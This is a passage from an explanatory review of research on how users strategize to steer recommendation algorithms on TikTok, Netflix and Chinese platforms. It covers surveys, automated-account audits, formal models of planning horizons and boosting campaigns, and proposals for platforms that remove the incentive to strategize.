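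The music player experiment supports this narrower sense, but it doesn't show how large the resulting forecast errors would be on a real platform. The film example shows how these errors could arise. The user's taste in films stays the same, but under the old algorithm they ignored comedies they liked to get more horror, and with the filter they would ignore horror films to get more comedies.

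## Whether users can steer real platforms, and what platforms can change

The music player experiment provides little evidence of how often people strategize on real platforms, or whether it works there, because its songs were random and its 47% figure for behavior elsewhere is unreliable. Researchers have since asked people more specific questions and used automated accounts to test how TikTok responds.

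### How common steering is

The largest of these surveys, of 591 Americans, was one of 19 studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which compared people's answers with those of AI models built to imitate them. The survey asked about recommenders, with 234 people answering about TikTok and 392 about Netflix. Hannah Li, who worked on the music player experiment, is a coauthor of the paper.

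About half of respondents (53% for TikTok and 54% for Netflix) said they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to see more or less of something. When asked about content they don't want to see again, 51% said that on TikTok they scroll past it faster than they otherwise would or change how they interact with other content, and 31% said the same for Netflix.

The thumbs question covers a lot of honest behavior, since someone who presses thumbs-up on a video they enjoy, to get more like it, is accurately reporting their taste. Scrolling faster than usual is closer to distortion. Both questions listed these answers, which may have prompted some people to choose them. The AI imitations were no substitute for asking people, because they chose the thumbs answer for Netflix 99.5% of the time.

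People describing their habits in their own words mention other signals. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They call ordinary actions meant to shape a feed "intentional implicit feedback". Twenty interviewees skipped posts for this purpose, 19 ran searches, 14 clicked on posts, and 12 stopped using an app or switched to another. Twenty-one used the "Not interested" button, but only two pressed "like" to steer their feeds.

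Most interviewees were 18 to 25, and the researchers chose them for variety, so these counts don't estimate how common each habit is. But two of the 34 interviewees mentioned the thumbs buttons, while half of the people in a large survey ticked that answer, which suggests that many who tick it wouldn't bring it up themselves.

Some people also try to steer what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, in which 32 said they had engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. In the survey by Peng and colleagues, 11% for TikTok and 7% for Netflix said that, to be polite or support a creator, they watch or like things they don't particularly enjoy. These results can both be right if most people who boost content for others also enjoy it.

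### How TikTok responds

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Each account showed interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic and watching 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in TikTok's main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.

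The researchers then copied the account's main-feed history to new accounts by sending TikTok the same viewing records. The copies started out alike, so apart from some randomness, their later feeds differed because of what each one did next. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped the topic, while others watched each video on it and then marked the video "Not Interested". For the final 200, half of each group went back to watching the topic and the other half continued as before. The researchers counted a "relapse" when an account that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than its counterpart that did not. They ran the sequence five times for each topic.

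| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share for an account that skipped everything | Runs where "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

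In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no personalization. The accounts that pressed the button had watched cooking videos first, so pressing it outweighed their earlier viewing. The cat-video user needs this kind of button, but TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press, where many people may never find it.

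Kaplan and colleagues warn that many feeds fill up with a topic again once the account stops objecting. But the accounts also went back to watching every video on the topic, so TikTok may just have been responding to that renewed interest, as a user who had changed their mind would want. For someone trying to avoid a topic, the more useful result is that 11 of 15 feeds filled up with it again after skipping, compared with only 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". Real users may also have an easier time than these accounts, which never showed interest in anything else that could replace the topic.

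Liking a TikTok video may do less to bring up similar videos than people expect. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) studied viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users, 66 of whom also supplied lists of videos they had liked. They used an AI model to compare the picture and sound of about 83,000 liked videos with those of the videos shown just before and just after. If a like quickly brought similar videos, the videos shown after it should have been closer to the liked video than those shown before. They were slightly farther away, by an average of 4.6 units for the nearest 10 videos on each side and 0.35 for the nearest 100. For scale, two similar gaming videos were 28 units apart, and a concert video was about 58 from each.

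This is good evidence that a like doesn't usually make the next videos more similar to the liked one, but likes may still have some effect. As the researchers suggest, people may tend to press "like" during a run of similar videos. Such runs end anyway, so this pattern could appear even if a like made the run last longer. To rule that out, the researchers would need to compare these moments with similar ones when people didn't press "like". The analysis also covers too short a window to catch an effect that took until the next day, since participants saw an average of 332 videos a day.

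Tests with automated accounts don't settle the question. *AutoLike* (2025) showed that an account could push TikTok toward a chosen topic or mood by liking matching videos and skipping the rest, but it didn't separate the effect of liking from that of skipping. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching videos for longer made the feed more personal, while liking videos at random did not. However, its accounts used TikTok's website, where the recommender may ignore likes. It also found that TikTok audit results are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date, and this may be true of all these findings.

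### Acting on a false belief

People who press "like" to steer TikTok may therefore be relying on a weak signal, and they would have trouble noticing that it is weak. Masood and colleagues sorted videos into 100 categories and found that about four of a user's top five categories changed from one day to the next. So someone who likes a cooking video will often see their feed change afterward in a way that looks like a response.

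A mistaken belief about the algorithm can lead people to distort their engagement without benefiting from it. If they keep that belief when the algorithm changes, they behave the same way as before, so the platform can forecast their clicks more easily, even though those clicks still misrepresent their tastes. But if a news story or a popular tutorial changes the belief, their behavior can shift without any change to the algorithm.

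### How far ahead a user must plan

Even with accurate beliefs, a user has to decide whether steering is worth the effort. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a user must plan to steer the algorithm. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Here the reflective side decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive side determines for how long, and the algorithm maximizes engagement. Tempting content keeps every user engaged longer, but some users get more value from the less tempting alternative.

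Suppose that enough other users favor the tempting content for the algorithm to show it by default. A user who accepts it gets a value of a in every round. A user who refuses it gets nothing in that round, but the refusal reveals their type, and the algorithm switches to the alternative, worth b per round. Refusing pays off only if the user's planning horizon, roughly the number of rounds they take into account, is longer than

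> b / (b − a)

If the alternative is worth 1, the user must look more than 5 rounds ahead when the tempting content is worth 0.8, and more than 20 when it is worth 0.95. Steering takes the most patience when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative, although the user then also loses the least per round by giving up.

A small costly signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier. If the click costs c and the tempting content holds the user k times as long as the alternative, the required horizon falls to

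> (b − a/k + c) / (b − a)

With values of 1 and 0.8, a click effort of 0.1, and tempting content that holds the user twice as long, the horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. If the platform hides the button and raises the click effort to 0.3, the horizon falls only to 4.5 rounds, and most of the benefit is lost.

In this model, the algorithm responds to the click only because the user also refuses the tempting content at least half the time, which makes that content no more profitable than the alternative. A platform that maximizes engagement would have no reason to act on clicks from people who keep watching anyway. TikTok did act on them in the audit, so it apparently doesn't maximize viewing time alone.

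These horizons are probably too short for real platforms. In the model, the algorithm starts with information about how each type of user behaves, so one refusal can be enough. On TikTok, cooking videos still made up 16% of the feed over 200 videos, despite being skipped.

### Steering on behalf of others

Some users who believe that platforms suppress certain content, such as posts by marginalized creators, organize campaigns to engage with it so that more people see it. Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that can't fully learn everyone's tastes. It estimates them from the strongest patterns in users' ratings (likes, views and other engagement expressed as numbers) and drops the weaker patterns, which may include a minority's tastes.

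Suppose 100 people rate a popular song 1 and a niche song 0, and 16 people do the reverse. In this simple case, the strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the number of people who share it, so 10 for the majority and 4 for the minority. If the recommender drops patterns weaker than 5, everyone gets the popular song.

Now 20 majority users rate the niche song 0.8. The weaker pattern's strength rises to just over 5, so the recommender keeps it and the minority gets the niche song. The 20 users still get the popular song because they rated it higher. A rating of 0.5 would have been too low to help the minority, and if the 20 users had rated the niche song above 1, they would have received it themselves.

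A platform that rewards engagement has a reason to tolerate this, because the ratings now total 132 instead of 116. A platform that only wants to match people with what they like also gains, because it serves the minority better. In Haupt and colleagues' model, by contrast, users who exaggerate can make things worse for others in their own group.

Users benefit only if the boost falls within a limited range, and Fedorova and colleagues' procedure for finding it requires users to coordinate by sharing information. Their welfare measure counts only the recommendations people receive, not the time they spend on content they wouldn't otherwise choose.

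They also simulated a campaign using data from Goodreads, a book-review site. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then added invented interactions with ten niche books and their authors to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, and overall accuracy barely changed. This shows that boosting can work, but not that existing campaigns do, because a real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Bots and organized negative reviewers could also exploit the way one person's engagement affects another's feed.

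### Removing the reason to strategize

A platform could respond to strategizing by tracking a less obvious signal. Cen and colleagues describe how Facebook might notice that people press "like" selectively and start measuring dwell time instead. Once users learn this, they can also change how they scroll. Many already do, judging by TikTok users who scroll faster past unwanted content and interviewees who skip posts on purpose. Correcting the data afterward is also difficult, because people strategize for different reasons and in different ways.

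Cen and colleagues would rather remove the incentive. They call a platform κ-trustworthy (κ is the Greek letter kappa) if it meets two conditions:

- A user cannot get a higher long-run payoff by strategizing than by behaving naively.
- A naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ.

The second condition rules out platforms so bad that no strategy helps. In the film example, a naive user's payoff was 0.70 and a strategic user's was 0.76, so the platform failed the first condition. If the platform modeled each film separately, it would be κ-trustworthy for that user for any κ up to 0.97.

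This definition depends on what users would actually gain from strategizing, but people act on what they think they would gain. In the music player experiment, information about the algorithm changed people's behavior even when they had nothing to gain from steering. So a platform may have to convince users that they don't need to strategize, as well as make that true.

Cen and colleagues propose two ways to make platforms more trustworthy. The first is to offer several algorithms. They describe a YouTube user who wants junk content in some moods and healthier content in others. If YouTube can model only one of these tastes, the user may do better by keeping two accounts. If YouTube offered an algorithm for each mood, the user could watch without strategizing under both.

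Such a choice helps only if people use it and the options are good. Three of Li and colleagues' interviewees had turned off personalization on Xiaohongshu, but all three turned it back on because the feed became less relevant. Xiaohongshu also lets people edit a list of interests, but interviewees either hadn't noticed this or saw no need for it. Offering a choice of algorithms also gives platforms another forecasting problem, because the people who pick one algorithm may differ from those who pick another.

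The second proposal is to give users real feedback channels. There is some demand for them. When Peng and colleagues gave people a list of controls they might want, respondents chose about two on average. The TikTok audit shows that a button can work even when the user has watched the video. But some of Li and colleagues' interviewees had to press "Not interested" many times before they saw much change, and one used it less as a result. Another preferred to swipe past posts instead of pressing the button, fearing that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it.

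Some platforms may not want to reduce strategizing. Cen and colleagues note that users' trust may not benefit a platform that profits enough from strategic behavior, makes little use of its data for prediction, or has users who are unlikely to leave.

The TikTok audit used automated accounts that followed fixed rules to test whether "Not Interested" changes the feed. It couldn't test whether people who know about the button and trust it would stop skipping videos they enjoy, so it also doesn't show that better controls would reduce strategizing.
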